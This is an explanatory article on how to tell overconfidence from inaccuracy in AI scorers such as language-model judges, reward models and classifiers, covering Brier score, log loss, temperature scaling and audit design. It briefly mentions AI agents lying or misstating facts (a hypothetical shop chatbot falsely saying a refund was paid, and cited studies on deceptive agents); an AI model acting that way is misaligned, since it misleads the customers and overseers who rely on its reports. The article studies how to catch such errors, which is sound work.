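# Confident but wrong: telling overconfidence from inaccuracy in models that score

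## What does it mean for a scorer to be confident but wrong?

A scorer is a model that returns a verdict, a score or a probability about something, such as a chatbot's reply, a medical scan or tomorrow's weather. Companies and researchers use scorers to grade chatbots, filter data and pick out cases a person should look at, mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. A scorer can fail by being wrong often or by reporting more confidence than its record warrants. It is confident but wrong when its confidence on a task is high and its accuracy is much lower.

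A shop runs a customer-service chatbot and wants to know whether the chatbot's replies are honest. A customer asks about a late refund, and the chatbot answers that the money went out on Monday. The shop's records show no payment. A second language model, the scorer, receives the conversation, the records and grading instructions, and returns the verdict "honest" at 95% confidence. The verdict is wrong, and the high confidence also makes the error harder to catch, because if the shop's staff review only the doubtful verdicts, they won't check this one.

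Researchers already use language models as scorers. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses one to label lies in the dialogues of AI agents, and *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses three to score the honesty of AI bargaining agents from 0 to 4.

The shop's scorer is a language-model judge, a general-purpose language model that takes grading instructions in plain words. Such judges usually either rate a single reply for a property such as helpfulness or toxicity, or pick the better of two replies, according to Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A reward model is a narrower tool, trained on human preferences to give each reply a number. Developers use these numbers to rank replies or guide a chatbot's training. The numbers aren't necessarily probabilities, which is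 why Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, excluded one reward model's raw scores from every measure that requires probabilities.

Decision models, a recent kind of scorer, choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing text. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested five of them as cheap detectors of hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements in a model's output. The last two kinds of scorer are older. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam, and a forecaster estimates the probability of a future event.

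### Reference labels, accuracy and calibration

Calling a verdict wrong requires an answer to compare it with, known as the reference label. Sometimes the label comes from an observed event, such as whether it rained, but more often people supply it. Guerdan and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which several people rate each item and the evaluators merge the ratings into one "gold label". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which tenured scholars or veteran journalists apply a written protocol and a senior expert settles the items on which they disagree. If the same disagreement keeps recurring, the team rewrites the protocol. For the lie-labeling judge, two annotators labeled 60 items without seeing the judge's output and then settled their differences.

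Accuracy is the share of a scorer's verdicts that match the reference labels, so errors in those labels distort it. Li and colleagues manually rechecked 26 answers from a hallucination benchmark that a cheap judge and an expensive one had both apparently misjudged. The evidence did not support the benchmark's label for 24 of them.

Confidence is the probability a scorer assigns to its own verdict being correct. A scorer is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Checking this takes many verdicts. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) explains that each input typically has only one observed outcome, so evaluators group verdicts with similar confidence and compare the group's average confidence with its accuracy. A scorer is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, like the imaginary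 AI in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is underconfident if its confidence is lower than its accuracy.

### Three ways to obtain confidence

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the confidence of language-model judges in three ways.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The prompt requests a verdict and a percentage, as OpenAI's factuality test SimpleQA does in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). This works with any model that can write a number. But the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing forces it to match how often the model is right. In one experiment in *Not One Belief* (2026), a model's stated confidence averaged 28% on a set of answers,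 59% of which were correct.

A second way to measure confidence is to read the model's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the verdict is "A" or "B", an evaluator can take the probability of each letter, rescale the two to sum to one, and use the larger as the confidence. Decision models return such probabilities directly.

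The probability that a model will write a word differs from the probability that the word is the right answer, and it shifts with the surrounding text, even though reading it looks more objective than asking the model how confident it is. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to four sets of questions, held the answers fixed, and changed only the text before them. The average token confidence went from 0.15 to 0.73. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when the answers followed a bare question, and overconfident in all 20 when the answers followed the prompt that had produced them. These models were answering questions rather than grading, but evaluators read a judge's token probabilities the same way. A report of overconfidence should therefore describe how confidence was measured.

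The third way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer. Tian and colleagues asked ten times, with the model's randomness set high enough for the answers to vary. They took the most common verdict and used its share of the ten as the confidence, so eight matching verdicts meant 80% confidence.

That share estimates how likely the model is to repeat its answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that a model might repeat a wrong answer because every attempt relies on the same misconception, memorized shortcut, or preference for an option in a certain position. The share is then 100% even though the answer is wrong. The share also depends on the number of possible answers. With four options, the most common answer gets at least a quarter of the votes even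 if the model picks at random, and with two verdicts it gets at least half. So 50% agreement is uninformative on a yes-or-no question but quite informative on a mathematics problem whose answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) also computes its confidence score from repeated answers but describes it, more carefully than most, as a measure of answer stability.

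### Four kinds of scorer

Confidence and accuracy can each be high or low, which gives four kinds of scorer. For example, people who pick wild mushrooms have to judge whether each one is edible or poisonous, and they include all four kinds.

| | Usually right | Often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Confident and correct: a picker with thirty years in the same woods names each mushroom at a glance and is hardly ever mistaken. | Confident but wrong: a picker who learned from a bad guidebook names each mushroom just as quickly, and cooks some that are poisonous. |
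| **Low confidence** | Accurate but uncertain: a biology student identifies nearly every mushroom correctly but doubts each verdict and throws half the basket away. | Uncertain and inaccurate: a first-time picker guesses, admits to guessing, and takes the basket to an expert. |

The cells are a simplification. Whether a scorer is "confident but wrong" depends on how far its accuracy falls below its confidence, not on a fixed level of accuracy. A scorer that averages 97% confidence and is right 75% of the time belongs in that cell, even though most of its verdicts are correct. But the first-time picker may be perfectly calibrated.

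A scorer's place in the table also depends on the task. The picker with thirty years in one forest could make dangerous mistakes in another country, where a deadly species resembles a familiar one. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that how overconfident decision models were depended more on the dataset than on the model.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) uses a closely related grid to sort single answers to financial questions, whereas the table above sorts scorers. It replaces confidence with consistency, meaning how far a model keeps to its answer when the question is reworded or translated, or its options are shuffled. Wrong answers that stay the same every time are the troublesome ones, because a check based on agreement alone would pass them as reliable.

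### An overconfident scorer and a single confident error

People use "confident but wrong" to describe either a single verdict or a scorer's whole record on a task, and the two uses need separate names. A confident error is a single wrong verdict given with high confidence, by default 0.9 or more, the cutoff Liu and colleagues also use. Overconfidence is a pattern across many verdicts.

Even a perfectly calibrated scorer makes confident errors. Of a thousand verdicts it gives at 95% confidence, about fifty will be wrong. If none were wrong, the scorer's confidence would be too low.

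The shop therefore cannot tell from the refund verdict alone whether its scorer is overconfident. It would have to collect a few hundred verdicts given with around 95% confidence and check them against reference labels. If 5% are wrong, the refund verdict was one of the errors to expect at that confidence, and the shop must decide whether it can accept that error rate. If 30% are wrong, the scorer is overconfident and the shop should stop relying on its confidence figure.

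A scorer can also be overconfident without making any confident errors. One that always reports 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points, yet none of its errors meet the 0.9 cutoff.

A scorer can have an acceptable calibration figure and still be confident but wrong in a particular case. *Trust, or Don't Predict* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that mislabels cancerous tumors at 99% confidence. Its average calibration error may be low because the average includes all the other scans, but the classifier may still be "fatally unreliable".

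### When people disagree about the right answer

The refund case could be checked against a ledger. Suppose instead that a customer asks which phone plan to buy, and the chatbot praises the expensive plan without mentioning that the cheap one would do. Every sentence in the reply is true, but some readers will call it honest and others misleading, and no record can settle the matter. In much of the scoring of a chatbot's character or behavior, the reference label is likewise a human judgment, and people may disagree about it.

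How much people disagree depends on the question. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had pairs of people decide whether replies committed particular violations from a rubric. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time and with a language-model judge 86.7% of the time, so on that rubric the judge matched a person about as well as another person did. Agreement was lower for broader traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) collected ratings from 151 people on traits such as boldness and guardedness. Their agreement on individual replies was between 0.18 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

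The three judges in *Used Car Salesbots?* gave exactly the same honesty score as a human rater in 27% to 56% of cases. Those figures probably understate how often they usually agree, because the researchers chose 15 of the 20 test negotiations for disagreement among the judges. The human was also stricter on average than all three judges, which suggests that part of the gap comes from different standards for honesty rather than different readings of what happened in the negotiation.

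Some disagreement between raters is only noise. Guerdan and colleagues separate lapses of attention from real differences in how people read the task. They add a third source, which is that a rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible still has to choose one, and the label doesn't record the rater's doubt. Other disagreement remains however careful the raters are, and *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* calls it "reasonable pluralism".

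Merging such ratings into a majority label distorts the measurement of confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose 60% of people call each of a hundred replies misleading and 40% call it honest. A scorer that gives "misleading" a probability of 60% every time matches human opinion exactly. Measured against the majority label, however, it is right every time, so it looks badly underconfident, while a scorer that gives 99% looks almost perfect. Partly for this reason, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration to the majority is the wrong standard where people inherently disagree.

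Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, offer a better one. They have the scorer estimate the probability that a random member of the relevant population would prefer one reply to another, so an ideal judge reports 50/50 when opinion is evenly split. If people divide 60 to 40 on the phone-plan reply, a verdict at 95% is overconfident whichever side it takes. The 95% is too high, but the evidence doesn't justify calling the verdict itself wrong.

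This yardstick works only with enough raters to reveal disagreement. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) checked its judges of answers about medical images against only one annotator, and concludes that a judge that disagrees with that annotator is "differently calibrated rather than demonstrably wrong". More raters do not always help. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people labeling research questions in astronomy agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels this inconsistent cannot be used to pass or fail a scorer. The study's remedy is to rewrite the criteria as conditions that a rater can check, and to measure how well people agree on them before scoring any judge.

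## Why is overconfidence a different failure from inaccuracy?

Accuracy doesn't depend on confidence, so two scorers that are each right 60% of the time have the same accuracy even if one reports 95% confidence and the other 60%. A scoring rule accounts for both accuracy and confidence by using a formula to turn a reported probability and the actual result into a penalty. For the most common rules, the average penalty splits exactly into parts, including one from misplaced confidence and one from wrong verdicts, so an evaluator can measure the two failures separately.

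### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade forecasters that would not tempt them into "playing the system", which meant forecasting whatever scored well instead of what they expected. For a scorer that gives a verdict with confidence c, the modern formula is

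Brier score = average of (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The shop's scorer called the false refund reply honest at 95% confidence, so the penalty for that verdict is 0.95², or 0.9025. A correct verdict at the same confidence would have cost 0.05², or 0.0025. (Brier's own version adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome, which doubles the figures when there are two outcomes.)

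Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to what happened. For a verdict given with confidence c, it is −ln(c) if the verdict is right and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. The log loss for the refund verdict is 3.00, and for a correct verdict at 95% it would have been 0.05. The Brier penalty for a single verdict can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit. It is 6.9 for a wrong verdict at 99.9% and infinite for a wrong verdict at 100%. Evaluators therefore cap the probabilities. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of recalibrating language-model judges, keep them at least one millionth away from 0 and 1.

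The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster can't expect a lower penalty by reporting something other than what they believe. A rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. Suppose a scorer is right with probability p and reports confidence c. Its expected penalty is

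p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the reported confidence. The second is zero only if c equals p, so the best report is the true probability.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the distance between c and y, without squaring. A scorer that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 if it reported 60% and 0.40 if it reported 100%, so the rule would reward overstating confidence. Under Brier's rule, forecasters who report only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them score worse on average than if they reported their actual chance of being right.

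Proper scoring rules can still rank imperfect scorers differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, and more data won't resolve the difference. A scorer that always reports 99.9% confidence and is right 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for guessing at random and reporting 50%. But its log loss is 1.38, twice as bad as the guesser's 0.69. An evaluator who is concerned about extreme confidence in wrong verdicts has a reason to prefer log loss.

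The Brier score and log loss also differ on smaller amounts of overconfidence. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) argue in *Beyond ECE* that being overconfident by five percentage points is far worse at 95% than at 55%. At 95%, the scorer makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies (10% instead of 5%), while at 55% the error rate rises only from 45% to 50%. The Brier score adds 0.0025 in both cases. Log loss adds about 0.021 at 95%, roughly four times the 0.005 it adds at 55%.

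### Four scorers

Suppose the shop tries four scorers, each of which reports the same confidence for every verdict. No real scorer is this simple, but the fixed confidence makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Scorer | Confidence | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.95 | 60% | 0.3625 | 1.23 |
| D | 0.60 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
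| Coin flip | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Scorer C is the confident but wrong one. It is right more often than a coin, yet both its scores are worse than the coin's. In a hundred verdicts, C's 60 correct ones add only 0.15 to its total Brier penalty, while its 40 errors add 36.1. D makes just as many errors, but they add only 14.4 because its confidence is lower. That lower confidence also means D's correct verdicts add more than C's, 9.6, but D's total penalty is still only 24, compared with 36.25 for C.

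Higher accuracy would not necessarily give C a better Brier score than D. If C were right 70% of the time but still reported 95% confidence, its score would be 0.27, which is worse than D's even though D would be less accurate.

B has the opposite fault, underconfidence. It reports 60% confidence in verdicts that are right 90% of the time. This is the main reason its Brier score is almost four times as high as A's, even though B is only five percentage points less accurate.

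### Splitting the score

The one-line proof above already splits the score of a scorer with a fixed confidence. A more general formula also covers scorers whose confidence varies. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits Murphy with the first such decomposition, published in 1973, and Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, traces its roots to work by Sanders ten years earlier. The evaluator first groups the verdicts by confidence. Then

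Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Miscalibration is the squared difference between a group's confidence and its accuracy, averaged over all the verdicts. Resolution is the squared difference between a group's accuracy and the scorer's overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. Resolution is high if the scorer is right much more often at some confidence levels than at others. Outcome uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the scorer's overall accuracy.

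In weather forecasting, the p in the last term is how often it rains, so the term is the same for every forecaster who covers the same days. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) applies the formula to a classifier's confidence in its top choice, where the outcome is whether that choice was right. For a scorer's verdicts, p is therefore the scorer's accuracy. Inaccuracy affects the score through this last term, while overconfidence affects it through miscalibration.

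A scorer with one fixed confidence has only one group, so its resolution is zero. Scorer C has an outcome uncertainty of 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24, and a miscalibration of (0.95 − 0.60)², or 0.1225. D has the same outcome uncertainty but no miscalibration, so the two scores differ only by the 0.1225 that C's overconfidence adds. B's 0.18 comes equally from underconfidence and outcome uncertainty, at 0.09 each. All of A's 0.0475 is outcome uncertainty.

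*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score, including log loss, divides into the same three kinds of term. C's log loss of 1.23 is the 0.67 that D also has plus 0.56 from miscalibration. Overconfidence therefore accounts for about a third of C's Brier score and almost half of its log loss.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the verdicts

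If the two failures are separate, it should be possible to repair one and leave the other as it was. Temperature scaling does this for confidence. It replaces each confidence c with

c′ = σ(logit(c) / T)

The logit of c is ln(c / (1 − c)), which is positive when c is above 50% and negative when it is below. σ converts a logit back into a probability. The temperature, T, is a positive number that is the same for every verdict. A temperature above 1 pulls confidence toward 50%, and a temperature below 1 pushes it away.

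A temperature of about 7.3 lowers scorer C's confidence from 95% to 60%, which gives C the same confidence, accuracy and scores as D. B needs a temperature of about 0.18, which raises its confidence from 60% to 90% and halves its Brier score to 0.09. Scaling doesn't change either scorer's verdicts, because dividing positive log-odds by the temperature leaves them positive, so a probability above 50% stays above 50%.

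Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They divided all of a multi-category classifier's raw outputs by the same number, T, which kept the top category the same. They chose the T that minimized log loss on labeled examples the classifier had not trained on. One of their image classifiers, a 110-layer ResNet, had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence) of 16.5% on a test with 100 categories. Temperature scaling reduced this error to 1.3% without changing the network's accuracy.

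The shop could apply the same repair. The refund verdict would still be "honest", which is wrong, but its confidence would drop from 95% to 60%, giving staff who review doubtful verdicts a reason to look at it. To get the verdict right, the shop would need a scorer that reads the payment records better, which no choice of T can provide.

Some recalibration methods, such as histogram binning, can change a classifier's top choice. Histogram binning sorts the classifier's probabilities into a few bins and replaces each one with the observed frequency in its bin, so categories that had different probabilities can end up tied. Gupta and Ramdas had ranked a version of this method best on calibration error, without reporting accuracy. Resin reanalyzed the predictions and found that the method had nearly eliminated miscalibration, measured category by category. But on the test with 100 categories,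 average accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score more than doubled. Smoothed isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from old probabilities to new ones, improved the Brier score and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 77.3%.

### A calibrated confidence can be useless

After C is recalibrated, every verdict carries 60% confidence, so staff who want to review the doubtful ones must review all of them or none. The same is true of D, which was calibrated from the start. Its 60% confidence is correct for its verdicts as a whole but doesn't help staff find the 40% that are wrong. Martin-Maroto and colleagues note more generally that if a classifier reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every prediction, it is perfectly calibrated but its confidence is completely uninformative.

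Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones tend to lie near 0% and 100%. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained on three occasions. A forecaster with no skill at telling the occasions apart could do no better than to forecast 30% every time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored a better 0.19.

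Two more imaginary scorers show what resolution adds. E reports 90% confidence on a quarter of its verdicts and is right on 90% of them. It reports 50% confidence on the rest and is right on half of them. F is right equally often in the same two groups, but it reports 99% confidence in the first and 95% in the second. Like C and D, both are right 60% of the time overall.

| Scorer | Confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score once calibrated |
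|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.95 always | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.3625 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.60 always | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| E | 0.90 or 0.50 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| F | 0.99 or 0.95 | 0.1539 | 0.03 | 0.3639 | 0.21 |

D and E are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but only E lets the shop set aside a quarter of the verdicts as fairly safe. C and F are both badly overconfident, and F has a slightly worse Brier score, but F's confidence is higher on the verdicts that are more often right. Someone who knew F's record could read its 99% as 90% and its 95% as 50%, and would then have scorer E. C's confidence never varies, so it can't show which verdicts are safer.

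Some real models resemble C more than F. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in their right and wrong answers and generally found no clear difference. In such a case, lowering every confidence figure would remove the overconfidence but not show which answers were wrong.

Temperature scaling cannot supply the missing resolution, because it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence. Afrin and Shihab tested this with eight small open models, which estimated the probability that answers to mathematics, coding and other tasks were correct. The models' average Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by reporting 50% every time. Temperature scaling, fitted on one task and applied to another, lowered the score by 0.147, to about 0.27, still slightly worse than 0.25. The models' ability to rank correct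 answers above incorrect ones stayed at 0.611, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the improvement came entirely from adjusting the probabilities.

### Is overconfidence only inaccuracy seen from another side?

A skeptic could accept this arithmetic and still doubt that the distinction matters in practice. On this view, a scorer is overconfident because it makes more errors than its confidence implies, so reducing the errors will also eliminate the overconfidence.

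Severe overconfidence requires a lot of errors. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, and since confidence can't exceed 100%, the gap can't exceed the error rate. A scorer that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most five percentage points. One that is right 60% of the time can be overconfident by up to 40, and C's gap is 35.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. The gap widened as questions became harder, because accuracy fell more steeply than confidence. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect in human judgment. Because of it, a scorer tested on hard cases will tend to look more overconfident than one tested on easy cases, even if both use confidence in the same way.

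But the error rate only sets an upper limit on the gap. C and D have the same error rate, yet C's gap is 35 points and D's is zero. B makes few errors, so they can't explain its gap of minus 30 points. Real models can also have similar accuracy but different confidence. Ding found that GPT-4.1 repeated its own answers more consistently than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, without being more accurate.

A more accurate image classifier can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared their ResNet with LeNet, a much older and simpler design. The ResNet was more accurate on the test with 100 categories, but its calibration error was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. A similar divergence occurred late in a single training run, when a network's error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the same images got worse.

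The trend looked different by 2021, when Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues examined 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that several of the newest families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. They also trained one type of classifier on datasets that ranged from 1.3 million to 300 million images. More data consistently raised accuracy but, after temperature scaling, barely changed one model's calibration error, which was 0.0185 with the smallest dataset, 0.0182 with the middle one and 0.0185 with the largest.

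Their results also include the best evidence for the skeptic. When the researchers blurred or otherwise corrupted the test images, accuracy and calibration generally got worse together, and the more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. Improving accuracy may therefore also improve calibration on unfamiliar material. But this is a tendency among image classifiers, and the 2017 networks are an exception.

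Knowing a scorer's accuracy and overconfidence gap is not enough to tell whether it is calibrated. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an example in which a judge gives half of the answers a 75% chance of being correct and the other half a 25% chance, and half of all the answers are correct. If the answers rated at 75% are correct 75% of the time, and those rated at 25% are correct 25% of the time, the judge is perfectly calibrated. If the answers rated at 75% are instead correct 25% of the time, and those rated at 25% are correct 75% of the time, every rating is off by 50 points. Accuracy and the overconfidence gap are the same in both cases, because the excess confidence in one group cancels the shortfall in the other.

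### Which failure costs more?

Minderer and colleagues also asked which model someone should choose when one is more accurate and another is better calibrated. They imagined a user who accepts a model's confident predictions and declines the rest. Declining a prediction carries a fixed penalty, as when a doctor has to examine a scan, and accepting a wrong one carries a larger penalty.

Researchers compared two image classifiers from the same family. The larger one had an error rate eight percentage points lower, while the smaller one had a calibration error 0.9 points lower. The larger model led to lower costs at every cost ratio they tried, as long as the user declined no more than 70% of the predictions. They found the same result in the other model families. For these models and this kind of decision, they advised choosing the most accurate model regardless of calibration, but noted that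 real costs are more complicated and could change the choice.

The first comparison was lopsided because an eight-point advantage in accuracy is much larger than a 0.9-point advantage in calibration. A fairer comparison in the same study was between a model with an error rate three points lower and one with a calibration error three points lower. The more accurate model was still cheaper in most practical settings.

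The design of the test matters more, because it compared the models at the same rate of declined predictions. If a user declines the least confident 20%, the confidence figures matter only for ranking the predictions. Scorer F would perform exactly as well as scorer E in this test, although F is badly overconfident and E is calibrated. The result therefore supports putting accuracy first when the user can fix the share of cases to decline. It has little bearing on a user who relies on the confidence figure itself, for instance by accepting every verdict above 90%.

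With a fixed cutoff like that, the actual values of the scores matter a great deal. Afrin and Shihab simulated a system that accepts an answer if the judge gives it at least a 50% chance of being correct. They recalibrated the judges with Platt scaling, a relative of temperature scaling that can also shift all the scores up or down, and fitted it on other tasks. This pushed many scores below the cutoff, and the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%. The expected loss per answer rose from 0.507 to 0.728, where declining an answer counts as a loss of 0.5. A user with a fixed cutoff therefore has to recheck it whenever someone recalibrates the scorer.

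## How is a confident but wrong scorer identified when reference labels exist?

To find out whether its scorer is confident but wrong, the shop can audit it by comparing a sample of its verdicts with reference labels. The audit needs only the verdict, the confidence and the label for each item. Choosing the items and getting the labels right are harder, and so is interpreting the results, because every common summary figure leaves something out.

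### Choosing the items

The items should come from the scorer's real work, because a judge that is calibrated on one task may not be calibrated on another. Afrin and Shihab found that recalibrating a judge for a new task did harm in 9% of cases when they used temperature scaling with 16 labels from that task, and in 34% when they used Platt scaling fitted on a different task. The methods differ as well as the labels, but the result suggests that a few labels from the shop's own conversations are worth collecting even if someone has already tested the scorer elsewhere.

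The simplest way to choose which verdicts to label is at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) warns that labeling mainly low-confidence verdicts leaves confident errors underrepresented. It recommends sorting the verdicts into confidence bands, drawing at random within each band, and weighting each band's accuracy by its share of all verdicts. This gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy even if the confidence figures are badly wrong, because they are used only to sort the verdicts.

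The accuracy estimate depends heavily on how the labels are divided among the confidence bands. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of a model that was right on 80.5% of a large set of exam questions. With 200 labels split equally among the bands, the estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points, because small bands got too many labels and large ones too few. Splitting the labels in proportion to band size cut the error to 2.5 points. A plain random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points, so bands only slightly improve the estimate of overall accuracy. They mainly let the shop collect extra labels at high confidence without distorting that estimate.

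The people who label the items shouldn't see the scorer's verdicts, which could sway them. The shop should also keep the audit items separate from any it uses to recalibrate the scorer or choose a cutoff, because reusing them will make the scorer look better than it is.

### Reading the results

Suppose the shop labels 200 randomly chosen verdicts and groups them by confidence.

| Confidence | Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy |
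|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 65% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 85% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 0.90 and above | 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

A reliability diagram plots the average confidence of each group on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident scorer's points lie below it. Here the first point is on the diagonal, and the last two are 15 percentage points below it. The diagram should also show how many verdicts each point represents, because a group of five can fall far from the diagonal by chance. In their charts, Choi and colleagues gray out cells with fewer than 20 answers.

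The next step is to compute the overconfidence gap by subtracting accuracy from mean confidence. Mean confidence is 79.5% and accuracy is 68.5%, so the scorer is overconfident by 11 percentage points. Errors can cancel out in the gap, as the last section showed with ratings of 75% and 25%, so it should accompany the diagram rather than replace it.

The shop should then look separately at the verdicts given at 0.9 or above, since its staff won't review those. Ten of the 50 are wrong. At an average confidence of 95%, a calibrated scorer would have made two or three errors.

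### How much can 50 verdicts tell?

Ten errors in 50 is an error rate of 20%, but another 50 verdicts would probably give a different figure. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 11% to 33%. That is wide, but it excludes the 5% error rate that the scorer's confidence implies. A calibrated scorer would make ten or more errors in 50 such verdicts in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 audits, so the shop can be fairly sure that this one is overconfident.

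An audit of 50 high-confidence verdicts can't reliably show that another scorer is better. If a rival made five errors in 50, its interval would run from about 4% to 21%. That overlaps the first scorer's interval, and the difference could easily be chance. With 40 errors in 200 high-confidence verdicts, the first scorer's interval would narrow to between 15% and 26%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many labels, so a small audit can identify a badly overconfident scorer but can't rank several similar ones.

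### Common measures and what they miss

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common summary of a reliability diagram. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of verdicts in each:

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the shop's audit, ECE is 11 points, the same as the overconfidence gap, because no group is underconfident. But ECE uses the absolute value of each group's gap, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) contains an example. Models trained on clean labels had an ECE of 7.0% and were overconfident by 6.6 points. After the researchers corrupted 10% of the training labels, ECE barely changed, to 6.4%, but the model was underconfident by 4.6 points.

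ECE also depends on how verdicts are grouped. Suppose a scorer gives half its verdicts at 91% confidence and is right on 99% of them, and gives the other half at 99% confidence and is right on 91%. If all the verdicts fall into one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 95% and ECE is zero. If each half is its own group, ECE is 8 points. Narrower groups can instead inflate ECE, because each contains fewer verdicts and chance alone pushes its accuracy away from its confidence. With 50 verdicts at 95% confidence, a perfectly calibrated scorer's accuracy would differ from its confidence by 2.5 points on average, and ECE counts that difference as miscalibration.

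The calibration slope avoids groups. It is the number a in the Platt scaling formula,

c′ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

when an evaluator chooses a and b to predict which verdicts are right. If a is 1 and b is 0, the confidence figures need no adjustment. A slope below 1 means that confidence is too extreme, which is the usual sign of overconfidence. The slope in the shop's audit is about 0.42 and b is about 0.13, so the formula turns a confidence of 95% into 80%.

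The slope can mislead if the evaluator ignores b. Scorer F from the last section reported 99% when it was right 90% of the time and 95% when it was right half the time. It was badly overconfident, but its slope is 1.33 because its accuracy changes more than its confidence. The overconfidence shows up in b, which is −3.9. Scorer C always reported 95%, so it has no slope.

The high-confidence error share is the share of a scorer's errors that it made at a confidence of 0.9 or above. In the audit it is 10 out of 63, or 16%. If the shop's staff review only verdicts below 0.9, they will miss this share of the errors. The share doesn't measure overconfidence. Scorer A, which always reported 95% and was right 95% of the time, was perfectly calibrated even though it made all its errors at high confidence. Overconfidence is measured by comparing reported confidence with the error rate among high-confidence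 verdicts, which is easy to confuse with the error share and is 20% in the audit and 5% for A.

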